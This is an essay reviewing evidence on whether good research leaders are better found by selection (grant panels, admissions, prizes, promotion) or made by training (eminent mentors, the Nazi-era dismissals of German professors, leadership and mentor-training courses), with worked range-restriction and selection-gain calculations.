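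The sharper disagreement is about which grants to include. Fang and colleagues left out scores worse than 20 because the NIH now seldom funds such applications. Among the remaining grants, those with scores of 2 or better earned clearly more citations, but between 3 and 20 the score made little difference. The earlier analysis also found the strongest relationship among the very best scores. Panels may therefore recognise a few exceptional proposals but mostly guess near the funding line. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the top 20% of applications, and the NIH could then choose among them by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers would also show how the grant itself affects a career.

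Both analyses leave out rejected applications, which produced no grant-funded papers to count. This is range restriction again, and its effect can be large. Let r be the validity of a score among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among those picked, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Then:

r(among those picked) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and a panel takes the top 10%, u is about 0.41. A validity of 0.42 among all applicants would then fall to 0.19 among those admitted, and anyone who studied only the admitted would think the panel much worse than it was. For the NIH, we can run the same formula backwards. A correlation of 0.09 among the best-scoring fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. This rough estimate suggests that the panels have a modest ability to judge projects, rather than none.

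### Admission to research training

Admissions committees face a harder task than grant panels, because they have to predict a career before it has begun. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) used records of 4,659 graduates from 80 American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. They tested whether college grades, admission test scores, the number of years between college and the programme, and traits such as age and sex predicted who later worked in a research setting, such as a university or a biotech company, and which of those graduates spent at least half their time on research. A statistical model combining all these measures could not usefully predict either outcome.

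For 593 students at two medical schools, Brass and colleagues found that the admissions committee's overall score, which took interviews and letters of recommendation into account, did not help predict who would drop out, how many papers the students would publish or where they would end up working. Among the 255 who had finished all their training, the papers they published during the PhD did not help predict where they went to work either.

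Programme directors are more confident than this record justifies. Brass and colleagues cite a survey in which over 70% of directors thought that time spent between college and the programme probably or definitely predicted who would finish, but their own study found no sign that it did. Kahneman was similarly confident in his assessments of officer candidates.

But these results can't show that the committees add nothing. Everyone in the data had been admitted, and Brass and colleagues accept that the range of committee scores may have been too narrow. An earlier study at Vanderbilt University, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, has the same limitation. It found that the test did not predict publications or first independent jobs, but it included only admitted students.

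The outcomes were also easy to meet. About 80% of the 4,659 graduates worked in a setting that counted as a success, which would include both the head of a famous laboratory and someone who carries out that person's ideas. A committee could be poor at predicting who stays in research and still be good at spotting future research leads, or the reverse. Brass and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that publications and time to degree depend more on the student's mentor and project than on anything a committee can measure. If they are right, that would favour the training view.

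### Choosing people and giving them time

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, funds people rather than projects. Universities nominate scientists, and a jury looks for those who have had a major success without their former mentor. Appointees typically get five years of generous support. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding. An R01 grant, by contrast, typically pays for a specified project for three to five years, and renewal is much less forgiving.

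In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether these terms lead to better research. They studied 73 scientists appointed by HHMI from 1993 to 1995. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizewinners worked in the same fields and had also impressed a senior jury, but depended mainly on NIH grants.

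The HHMI scientists already had better records, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each person's chance of appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, career stage and similar facts. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. In their preferred analysis, they also compared each scientist's output with that person's output before the appointment, which removes any constant difference between people, such as the Q that Sinatra and colleagues estimated.

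| Extra papers by HHMI scientists | Before weighting | After weighting | Weighted, and compared with own earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 39% |
| Top 5% by citations | 108% | 67% | 55% |
| Top 1% by citations | 162% | 126% | 97% |

In the bottom row, about two fifths of the apparent advantage in top papers disappears in the preferred analysis, which shows how much selection matters here. The remaining advantage is 97%. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%, but it is still a large difference among people who were all highly accomplished.

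Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops, papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI scientists had about 35% more of them. This is some evidence that secure funding encouraged risks, since simply picking the most talented people should have led to fewer flops. But the HHMI scientists published more papers of every kind, and their flops per paper rose much less, which weakens the evidence.

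The timing is some evidence that the funding had an effect. The two weighted groups performed similarly for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. If the jury had just picked people during a temporary run of success, many of those runs would have ended by then.

Even so, the comparison can't fully separate HHMI's choice of scientists from its treatment of them. The jury read the nominees' plans, and may have recognised scientists who were about to try something bold and would have done so on NIH money too. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and did not publish more papers per dollar. HHMI could have separated these explanations by choosing randomly among its finalists. Researchers could not compare nominees just above and just below a cutoff, because the jury gave letter grades instead of a continuous score.

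NIH grant scores also raise doubts about panels in general. When HHMI scientists applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prizewinners, although the HHMI scientists' papers had been cited more. The HHMI scientists may have put less effort into their applications because they had other money. But reviewers who want detailed plans and preliminary results may also mark down people a jury looking for originality would choose.

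### Promoting the best worker

Organisations often choose leaders by promoting whoever is best at the job below. In research, that might mean giving a team to the strongest experimenter. The Peter Principle, which comes from a 1969 satire, holds that people who keep being promoted for doing well will end up in jobs they do badly.

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested the idea on sales staff, whose results are easy to measure. Of the 38,843 workers in their data, from 131 American firms, 1,553 became managers. A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Benson and colleagues judged the new managers by how workers' sales changed when those workers changed managers. Managers who had sold twice as much before promotion reduced each subordinate's sales by about 6%, though the estimate only just passes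 a loose test of statistical significance.

Selection alone could explain why better sellers made worse managers. If firms promote weak sellers only when they show unusual promise as managers, those who get promoted will manage better than the top sellers, even if selling and managing ability are unrelated in the workforce as a whole. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. Among these borderline cases too, the better sellers made worse managers, so the firms had apparently accepted less managerial promise from them.

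A promotion rule designed only to pick good managers would have raised their average quality by an estimated 30%. It would have put less weight on sales and more on experience of sharing sales with colleagues. But the firms were not necessarily wrong to promote strong sellers, since the hope of promotion may make everyone sell harder. A laboratory that gives teams to its best experimenters may likewise be rewarding good work rather than trying to find good leaders. If so, the failures of those it promotes would not show that leadership ability is too rare to find.

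### Choosing people who want to lead

Most fellowships and founder programmes choose from people who apply, so they first select for wanting the role. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps in a laboratory experiment with 555 people, mostly students. Each participant rated how much they wanted to manage on a scale from 1 to 10. In about half the sessions the keenest became managers, and in the rest managers were chosen by lottery.

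Each manager led four randomly formed teams of three through short sets of numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was its lowest score across the three types of problem, so the manager had to match people to problems, notice which type was falling behind and keep everyone working. Because each manager led several random teams, the researchers could separate the manager's contribution from the luck of getting able teammates.

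A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, after allowing for how good everyone was at the problems. But teams led by the 96 volunteers did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams led by the 90 people picked by lottery. The volunteers tended to overrate their social skills, compared with their scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

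Weidmann and colleagues found that the best predictor of a good manager was a test of allocating resources sensibly, followed by a test of reasoning. They estimate that choosing managers by the resource test, rather than letting the keenest take charge, would improve performance by 0.7 standard deviations. The test also modestly predicted performance outside the laboratory. Among grocery store managers in South America, those who scored one standard deviation higher performed 0.19 standard deviations better.

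So selectors can measure some kinds of leadership ability better than they usually do. But the experiment covers only part of a research lead's work. The managers assigned people to problems, but the experimenters had chosen the problems, and the teams knew their scores within minutes. Wanting to lead may also be more useful in a job that requires years of conviction than in a two-hour session.

### Early stars

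Some funders try to find exceptional people very young. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. The review covered 34,839 top performers in 19 datasets, as quoted in the newsletter The Common Reader (*High performers are late bloomers*). The advocacy group Sport for Life sums up the finding for sport in a headline that 90% of elite young performers never become elite adults.

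Early selection works better than that figure suggests. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.42, and a selector picks the top 1% of young people. About 91% of them would fall outside the top 1% as adults, but each would still have about nine times the average person's chance of reaching it. Brooke Macnamara, who co-wrote the review, told Purdue University that many early top performers continue to do well.

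According to RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a summary from Güllich's university, the review's other main finding was that world-class adults had improved more gradually in their early years than people who ended up just below that level, and had practised a wider range of disciplines. Range restriction would weaken the link between early and adult performance, but would not normally reverse it. A reversal could occur if training academies keep their early stars even after others have overtaken them, which would fill the level just below the top with fast starters. It could also mean that broad early experience helps. In either case, a funder who takes only the most advanced 20-year-olds would miss many of the people who later become the best.

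### What selection adds, compared with a course

A simple formula shows how much a selector gains from an imperfect score. If scores and later performance are both measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, the best straight-line prediction of someone's performance is their score multiplied by the validity. For a group, therefore:

gain = validity × average standard score of those picked

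Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated the validity of structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, at 0.42 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. This was the highest of any hiring method they compared, and it is a reasonable upper figure for validity. They argued that earlier reviews had corrected too much for range restriction, and they cut the estimate for tests of general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Critics replied that they corrected too little. None of these figures comes from choosing research leads, whose performance is much harder to measure.

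If a programme takes the top 10% of a large pool, those it picks score an average of 1.755 standard deviations above the pool's mean. With a validity of 0.42, the gain is 0.42 × 1.755, or 0.74 standard deviations. A course that improved everyone by 0.3 standard deviations would add less than half as much. The table shows how the gain changes with a smaller pool or a validity of 0.19, which is close to both the rough NIH estimate and the result for grocery managers.

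| Who is picked | Average score | Gain at validity 0.42 | Gain at validity 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of a large pool | 1.755 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Best of 10 candidates | 1.54 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Best of 5 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Best of 3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

With good interviews, selection beats the course unless there are only two candidates. With the weaker score, the course matches or beats selection when there are ten or fewer candidates. A fellowship with thousands of applicants should therefore take great care over how it selects. A funder looking for someone to start a particular alignment project, who may find only three plausible people, has more to gain from helping whoever gets the job. If the course works as well for strong candidates as for others, selecting the top 10% and then training them would add 1.04 standard deviations.

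A panel can raise the average quality of the people it admits and still reject most of the best applicants. Suppose only people at least two standard deviations above the average applicant can lead a research agenda, about 2.3% of the pool. If a panel with a validity of 0.42 admitted the top 10%, these people would make up about 9% of those admitted, but the panel would still reject about six in ten of them.

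The formula also measures only the gain to a single employer. An institute that hires the best of ten candidates gains 0.65 standard deviations, but the field gains only if that person does more good there than they would have done elsewhere. If competing institutes all improved their interviews, they would partly be taking good people from each other. A course that works increases the total amount of good judgment, so a funder who cares about the whole field should value it more than the table suggests.

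## What students gain from eminent mentors

If people can learn research judgment from one another, students who work with outstanding scientists for years should be among those who learn the most. Many of these students become outstanding themselves. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), Harriet Zuckerman traced the careers of Americans who won Nobel Prizes in science between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as graduate students or assistants for someone who also won a Nobel Prize. Ten of these mentors had trained 30 laureates between them.

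The laureates told Zuckerman that their mentors had taught them how good a piece of work had to be and given them a sense of which problems were important. They valued this more than any facts or techniques. But they could not know how they would have turned out with a different mentor.

### Choosing, teaching and sponsoring

Zuckerman thought teaching was only part of the explanation. Eminent scientists sought outstanding students, ambitious students sought the leaders of their field, and either could turn the other down. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, she found that most laureates had been quite selective about their mentors and had usually chosen them before either won a prize. These students had recognised who was doing important work before the Nobel committees did, so they may already have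 had good research taste when they arrived. Over half the laureates also had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or doctors and could have helped them work out where to apply.

Mentors can also help former students get recognition. Zuckerman gives many examples of laureates who nominated their students for the prize and lobbied for them. Her interviews led the sociologist Robert Merton to argue, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. When a junior scientist publishes with a famous one, people may overlook the junior scientist at first. But the association becomes an advantage if they later do good work alone, because people then give them more credit for the early papers too.

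Evidence from economics suggests that connections matter. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) compares winners of the economics prize with other plausible candidates, and reports that the best way to win is to have a laureate among one's students. In many cases, the student won first. These professors are unlikely to have learned their judgment from their students. Past laureates can nominate candidates, so some students may have nominated their old professors, but strong professors also attract strong students.

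The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports that 702 of 736 Nobel laureates belong to a single academic family tree. This figure means little without a comparison to a random set of professors, who might be almost as well connected. The tree uses a broad definition of mentoring, and every scientist with two mentors joins two branches.

### Early and late students of the same mentor

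In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) found that eminent mathematicians' later students did worse than their earlier ones. If eminent mentors succeed mainly by attracting the best students, the later students should do better, because the mentors are better known by then.

Malmgren and colleagues studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and counted how many students each later trained. This number is a rough measure of success, since it rises with publications and is much larger for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. To see what chance alone would produce, they randomly reassigned students to supervisors 1,000 times, keeping each person's graduation year and number of students the same.

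Among mathematicians whose mentors trained ten or more students, those who graduated in the first third of their mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those who graduated in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three went on to train 37% more than expected. Mathematicians therefore do not simply copy the number of students their mentors trained.

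One explanation is that mentors have less time for each student as their groups grow and their other duties increase. This would favour the training view, since the same mentor would get different results by teaching differently. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who hoped to train many students themselves may have sought out these mentors early, while less ambitious students came later. A third possibility is that successful early students made the mentor's reputation and so attracted the later ones, which would mean that some mentors reached ten students because their first few did well.

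The number of students someone trains is also a poor measure of research judgment, because a mathematician can supervise 20 people on a problem that nobody else cares about.

### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to compare mentors who attracted equally good students. They used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each mentor who later won a scientific prize with others who had been similar up to the year of the prize on 11 measures, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. They reasoned that mentors with similar records would attract similar students.

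They counted only the prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize, so the students could not have chosen their mentor because of it. The table shows how much more likely these students were to succeed than the students of the matched mentors. The adjusted columns are odds ratios, which for rare outcomes are close to ratios of probabilities. A "superstar" is someone who won a prize, joined the National Academy and ranked in the top quarter of their field by citations.

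| Student's later success | Future prizewinner as mentor, raw ratio | Future prizewinner as mentor, adjusted | Academy member as mentor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Joined the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Became a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The raw ratios hardly changed when Ma and colleagues kept only students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. They changed much more after adjustment for the mentor's record and for the student's own citations and coauthors, which mostly came after the training. If a good mentor helps students write better papers, adjusting for the citations to those papers hides part of the mentor's effect, so the adjusted ratios may be too low. They are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for winning a prize runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, but the intervals for the other two outcomes start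 at almost exactly 1, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

The last column suggests that sponsorship plays a part. Students were more likely to join the National Academy if their mentor was a member than if their mentor was a future prizewinner, and the academy's members elect its new members. Counting prizes may also partly measure who belongs to a small elite. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research which found that a small group of elite scientists wins more and more of the prizes, even though the number of prizes has grown.

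Ma and colleagues checked in several ways whether the two groups of students were equally able. The students' first jobs were at similarly ranked universities, and IQ data for a sample of them showed no significant difference between the groups, though IQ is a poor guide to ability among people with doctorates.

The third check is harder to interpret. For about ten years after graduation, students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, before overtaking them. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes their result more convincing, since an early lead usually grows. The prizewinners' students may have learned to take on harder problems that led to success later. But the two groups already differed soon after graduation, and they may have differed before they met their mentors.

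Because prizes are so rare, even a small initial difference in students' ability could greatly change their chances of winning one. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and the best 1% of students win a prize. If the students of future prizewinners were 0.3 standard deviations better on average, about 2.1% of them would win, which is roughly the adjusted ratio in the table. Checks on first jobs and IQ could easily miss a difference that small. For the same reason, the mentors could have produced the whole gap by improving their students by only 0.3 standard deviations, so the doubling doesn't imply that mentoring transforms people.

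The most successful students tended to work on topics other than their mentor's and to write only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that mentors pass on a general skill, such as choosing problems or framing questions, which students can apply to new subjects. If students mainly benefited from inheriting a promising topic, those who stayed on it should have done best.

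Staying with the mentor's topic would often have been an advantage. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, compared prizewinners' topics with others that had been growing similarly. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinners' topics had 40% more papers a year and 33% more citations than the comparison topics. So the students who did best were often not in a position to benefit from that growth.

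This is some of the better evidence that research judgment can be passed on, but the link between independence and success holds across all the students in the analysis, including those whose mentors never won a prize. It may only show that able, confident people are more likely to work independently. Independent work also makes it easier for a prize committee to see who deserves the credit, as Merton's account of joint papers would suggest. A stronger test would be whether having a future prizewinner as a mentor helps students who change topics as much as those who don't.

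Students may also have known things about their mentors that publication records don't show. Two chemists with the same citations can have very different reputations among people who have heard them speak, and the best students would hear about it. The mentors who later won prizes also may not have owed them to their own ability. If a student's discoveries helped the mentor win, grouping mentors by their later prizes would make the mentor look like the cause of the student's success.

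### When a government removed the professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most university professors. Over two years the universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to study what happens to students when their department suddenly gets worse. The government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, so the losses did not depend on how promising the students were.

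The losses were also uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin 5 of its 13, while many departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors, who included John von Neumann and Richard Courant, had produced almost half of German mathematics, measured by citations. Most soon emigrated, and universities took years to fill their posts.

Waldinger's data cover 690 students who completed mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. A simple comparison of departments would mix selection with training, because the best students went to the best places. About 25% of students from the top ten departments later became full professors, against 12% of the others. Waldinger instead compared changes over time:

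effect of the dismissals = (after − before, where professors were dismissed) − (after − before, where none were)

Waldinger compares departments with and without dismissals to estimate how much a department's quality, measured by its professors' average citations, affected its students' chances of becoming professors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the share of students who became professors fell from 30% to 15% in departments with dismissals and from 15% to 12% in the rest. The dismissals would then account for 12 of the 15 percentage points lost in the affected departments. If they had also lowered those departments' quality by 1.2 standard deviations, each standard deviation would correspond to a change of 10 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as Waldinger reports they had before 1933.

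| Outcome | All students | Gain from a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted for decades. They are hard to explain if doctoral students arrive with all the ability they will ever have. They also make it more likely that good doctoral training accounts for part of Q, the stable personal factor in scientific careers.

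Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, supports this reading. It used the same dismissals and found that a department's quality made no difference to its professors' productivity, although it mattered a great deal to doctoral students. Professors did depend on good coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. This may be because people learn most from colleagues early in their careers, or because they need a department's contacts only until they have their own.

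Disruption could also have caused some of the harm. Students typically spent three years on a thesis, so many would have lost their supervisor partway through. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most, and that Waldinger ruled out the higher number of students per professor as the cause. This suggests that the harm came from losing good professors rather than from general upheaval, though losing a brilliant supervisor mid-thesis is probably more disruptive than losing a mediocre one.

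Selection may also explain part of Göttingen's decline after 1933, if the best students chose to go elsewhere. German students often moved, and about 30% of those in the data had changed university at least twice. Excluding Jewish students did not change the results, so their departure does not explain the decline.

The larger difficulty is that Waldinger's study can't separate judgment from everything else that good professors provide. The dismissed mathematicians could no longer suggest problems or criticise drafts, but they also couldn't recommend former students for posts at German universities. This matters most for the result on becoming a professor and less for the one on citations, although well-connected mathematicians are also cited more. The study is good evidence for a training effect of some kind, but weaker evidence that the students missed training in how to choose problems.

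### Know-how, group size and a mentor's time

Some of what mentors pass on is practical knowledge about publishing. In 2018 Vedran Sekara and colleagues described a "chaperone effect" in scientific journals. According to the summary in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), scientists who want to lead a paper in a given journal benefit greatly from having published there before with a senior mentor. The effect is strongest in high-impact journals. Junior authors may learn what a journal's editors want, a narrower skill than knowing which problems are worth years of work. The effect may also arise because editors trust a familiar name, or because junior scientists who publish in top journals are better than those who don't.

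If good mentoring depends on the mentor's time, students in large groups should get less good mentoring. Xing and colleagues tested this with records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They measured group size by counting the people a mentor trained in the five years before and after a student's graduation, then compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. They counted students as having survived in academia if they trained at least one person themselves within 25 years.

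By the 1990s, students from large groups were 30% to 40% less likely to stay in academia than students from small ones. Those who stayed had more citations and trained more students than those who stayed from small groups. When students who left are also counted, those from small groups generally did better, though chemists from large groups trained more students.

Harsher selection alone could explain why survivors from large groups look better. Suppose that large and small groups take equally able students and teach them equally well, but that only the best 30% survive in large groups, compared with the best 45% in small ones. The survivors from large groups would then be about 0.28 standard deviations better on average. The actual gap from selection would be smaller, because luck and personal circumstances also affect who stays.

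Xing and colleagues matched students on many recorded traits, and the pattern mostly remained. They think the likely cause is how mentors divide their attention. In large groups, the students who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. This could mean that attention helps students succeed, or that busy mentors save it for students who already look promising.

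Xing and colleagues found that students benefit from writing papers with a mentor. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' findings, but Xing and colleagues counted papers written during training, while Ma and colleagues measured the share of a student's whole output. Students may do best if they work closely with a mentor at first and then move on to their own problems.

Students may also benefit from having more than one mentor. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that those who combined ideas from their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors were more successful. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones. That could be because postdoctoral researchers are readier to learn how to lead, but mentors can also select them more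 accurately because they already have a doctoral record.

*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) found that, among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, those who had several supervisors went on to train more students than those who had one. Scientists whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Combining distant fields often fails but occasionally produces something new. A funder who wants a few original research agendas might accept that risk more readily than a student who needs a job.

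## Leadership and management courses for new principal investigators

An apprenticeship under a good mentor takes years, and there aren't enough good mentors for everyone who wants one. A course can teach a hundred people in a few days. If courses improve how people lead, they could produce better research leads much faster and in greater numbers than mentoring can.

New PIs are a good group for testing whether research-leadership judgment can be trained. They have passed several selections for research ability but hardly any for managing people. Few of them get any training in how to run a group, as Wides, Mertz and Lindstaedt (2014) point out in *Building Leadership among Laboratory‐Based and Clinical and Translational Researchers*. They therefore probably differ a great deal in how well they manage, which leaves a course plenty of room to help.

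### What the courses teach

HHMI and the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, another private funder of biomedical research, ran one well-documented course for 128 postdoctoral researchers and new faculty in 2002, and a revised version for 100 people in 2005. All attendees were current or former grantees of one of the two funders. The course led to the funders' free handbook, *Making the Right Moves* (2006). Their companion guide for organisers of similar courses, *Training Scientists to Make the Right Moves* (2006), includes the full 2005 timetable.

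The course began on a Monday evening with an hour-long lecture on leadership in science. Participants spent all of Tuesday in groups of 20 with a professional trainer, discussing the results of two questionnaires about their personality and skills. They had two hours on leadership styles, an hour on giving and receiving feedback, an hour on working with others, and 90 minutes on getting work done through others. Power within organisations and setting goals got half an hour each.

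Wednesday covered universities and tenure, project planning, time management and mentoring. On Thursday, participants discussed mentoring again, along with collaboration, gender bias, teaching and career strategy. In an optional evening session, scientists acted out an NIH panel reviewing one good and one poor grant application. Friday covered funding, budgets and case studies based on problems in participants' own laboratories.

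| Subject | Hours in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Leadership, including feedback and delegation | 7.5 |
| Mentoring, collaboration and gender bias | 5 |
| Project planning and time management | 4 |
| University structure, tenure and career strategy | 4 |
| Winning grants and budgeting | 3 |
| Teaching | 2 |
| Case studies | 2 |

None of these 27.5 hours was specifically about how to choose a research problem, though project planning came closest. After two hours of talks and questions, teams of eight to ten worked on a case over lunch. They got a set of objectives, a budget and a list of possible staff and collaborators, and scored points for completing objectives and using the money well. Because the objectives were given, the teams practised carrying out a plan without having to judge whether it was worthwhile. Some participants said afterwards that they had wanted to know how to prioritise projects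 with a new laboratory's limited resources.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was the first university to copy the course, and cut it to 16 hours over two days. Of its 11 sessions, the one closest to agenda-setting judgment was about a lab head's vision. According to Wides and colleagues, participants complained that developing a vision for research was too broad a topic, so the organisers changed the focus to promoting one's research.

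The best-known provider in Europe is EMBO, an organisation of life scientists that has run leadership courses for about 20 years. Its course for group leaders lasts three or four days. According to EMBO, it covers managing teams, communicating well, resolving conflict and handling workloads. Much of the material comes from the participants' own experience. IndiaBioscience's *EMBO Laboratory Leadership for Group Leaders*, an announcement of the 2025 courses in India, describes applicants as already having excellent research skills, including developing hypotheses and planning. The course teaches them to apply those skills to working with people.

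A three-day course at Rockefeller University in New York goes slightly further. The university's *The fine art of managing science* describes sessions on negotiation, laboratory operations, mentorship and coping with the uncertainty of research. The last topic is closer to deciding when to stop a project, though it may have more to do with maintaining a team's morale.

### What participants thought

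HHMI and the Burroughs Wellcome Fund evaluated their courses more thoroughly than most organisers do. At the end of the 2005 course, 91 of the 100 participants filled in an evaluation form. More than 90% rated the course's content and its relevance to their work as excellent or very good, and 97% said they would recommend it to colleagues. More than 90% of those who already had laboratories expected to change how they managed them. The most popular session was the mock NIH panel.

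The organisers did not repeat the survey later, but in 2002 they had surveyed participants again after six months and after a year. The answers hardly changed, so participants' enthusiasm lasted well beyond the course. But the organisers did not compare participants in either year with similar scientists who had not attended.

According to their guide, such surveys are weak because participants want organisers to think they have learned something, and may believe it themselves. In the 2005 answers, postdoctoral researchers thought they were more likely to use what they had learned than junior faculty did, which may be a sign of this. Faculty may have known more of it already, or may have found out how hard it is to change a laboratory.

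UCSF's results were just as positive. In 2011 every respondent said they would recommend the course, and 97% said they would use it in their leadership. Wides and colleagues acknowledge that nobody followed participants up after the course. Yet UCSF could have compared participants with the applicants it turned away. It enrolled 628 people in six courses and typically had room for about 80% of applicants, which implies roughly 150 unsuccessful applications. The organisers gave priority to people closest to leading a group, but they could have made the comparison fairer by drawing lots among applicants at the same stage.

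EMBO does not seem to have published a comparison with non-participants either. It shares reflections from former participants, and the magazine The Cancer Researcher, which covered a similar workshop for junior PIs in autumn 2025, quotes attendees who found it essential or valuable. Such comments help other scientists decide whether they would enjoy a course.

### Four levels of evidence

Psychologists who study training usually sort its outcomes into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. These levels can be used to evaluate, for example, a course that teaches PIs to give feedback.

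1. **Reaction:** the PIs say the course was useful.
2. **Learning:** they can give better feedback in a practice exercise, or know more about how to do it.
3. **Behaviour:** they give better feedback in their own laboratories, which researchers often call transfer.
4. **Results:** the laboratory does better research, or fewer students leave.

The HHMI and UCSF surveys measure almost only participants' reactions to the courses. Participants who intend to manage differently may not go on to do so. Funders care most about results, but these take the longest to appear and depend on much besides the PI's training.

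### A randomized trial of mentor training

The evidence is better for one part of the job, mentoring. In *Training mentors of clinical and translational research scholars*, Pfund, House and colleagues (2014) tested whether a course makes scientists better mentors by choosing at random who would take it. The trial ran at 16 American academic health centres from June 2010 to July 2011. It was open to faculty whose trainees spent at least half their time on clinical or translational research, which connects laboratory findings to the treatment of patients. Sorkness (2013) reports that 283 pairs of mentors and mentees joined and that 98% stayed.

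The course lasted eight hours, usually in four two-hour sessions. Small groups of mentors discussed case studies with two trained facilitators. The cases covered six skills: communicating well, agreeing on expectations, checking what a mentee understands, dealing with diversity, encouraging independence, and supporting a mentee's career. Mentors then rated themselves on these skills with a 26-item questionnaire, described in *The Mentoring Competency Assessment*. The main outcome was the change in each mentor's total score.

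Trained mentors reported more improvement than the control group, and more of them said they had changed how they mentored. Their mentees also reported larger improvements in the mentors' skills (p = 0.003) and more changes in the mentors' behaviour (p = 0.002) than the control group's mentees did.

Because the assignment was random, selection is an unlikely explanation too, which is an advantage over the surveys. The mentees' answers are some evidence of a change at the third level. The remaining doubt is whether knowing about the training affected the ratings. Mentors knew whether they had taken the course, many mentees may have known as well, and people who know that someone has had training may look for signs of it.

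The improvement that mentees reported in their mentors' skills also came from retrospective ratings, in which people rate the mentor's skill before and after the course, but make both ratings once it is over. Mentors' own gains were larger on these ratings than when they rated themselves once before the course and again after it. Retrospective ratings could be more accurate, because a mentor who learns what good mentoring involves may realise that their earlier self-rating was too generous. But they also make it easy to report progress that didn't happen, by remembering the mentor's earlier skill as worse than it was.

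The trial's registration, *NCRR ARRA Development-Workforce Development* (2009), allowed nine months for training and three for follow-up. That is long enough to see whether mentors hold better meetings, but too short to see whether their mentees become better scientists. Even a much longer follow-up of these 283 mentees could easily miss an effect on careers. If 30% of mentees in the control group became independent investigators, about 46% of those with trained mentors would have to do so for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

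Many institutions have adapted the course anyway, and federal funders increasingly expect mentors to show that they have had training, according to *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program*, an account of later workshops. The paper presents this growth as a move away from the belief that some faculty are naturally good at mentoring. Institutions have changed their minds, but that is not further evidence that the training works.

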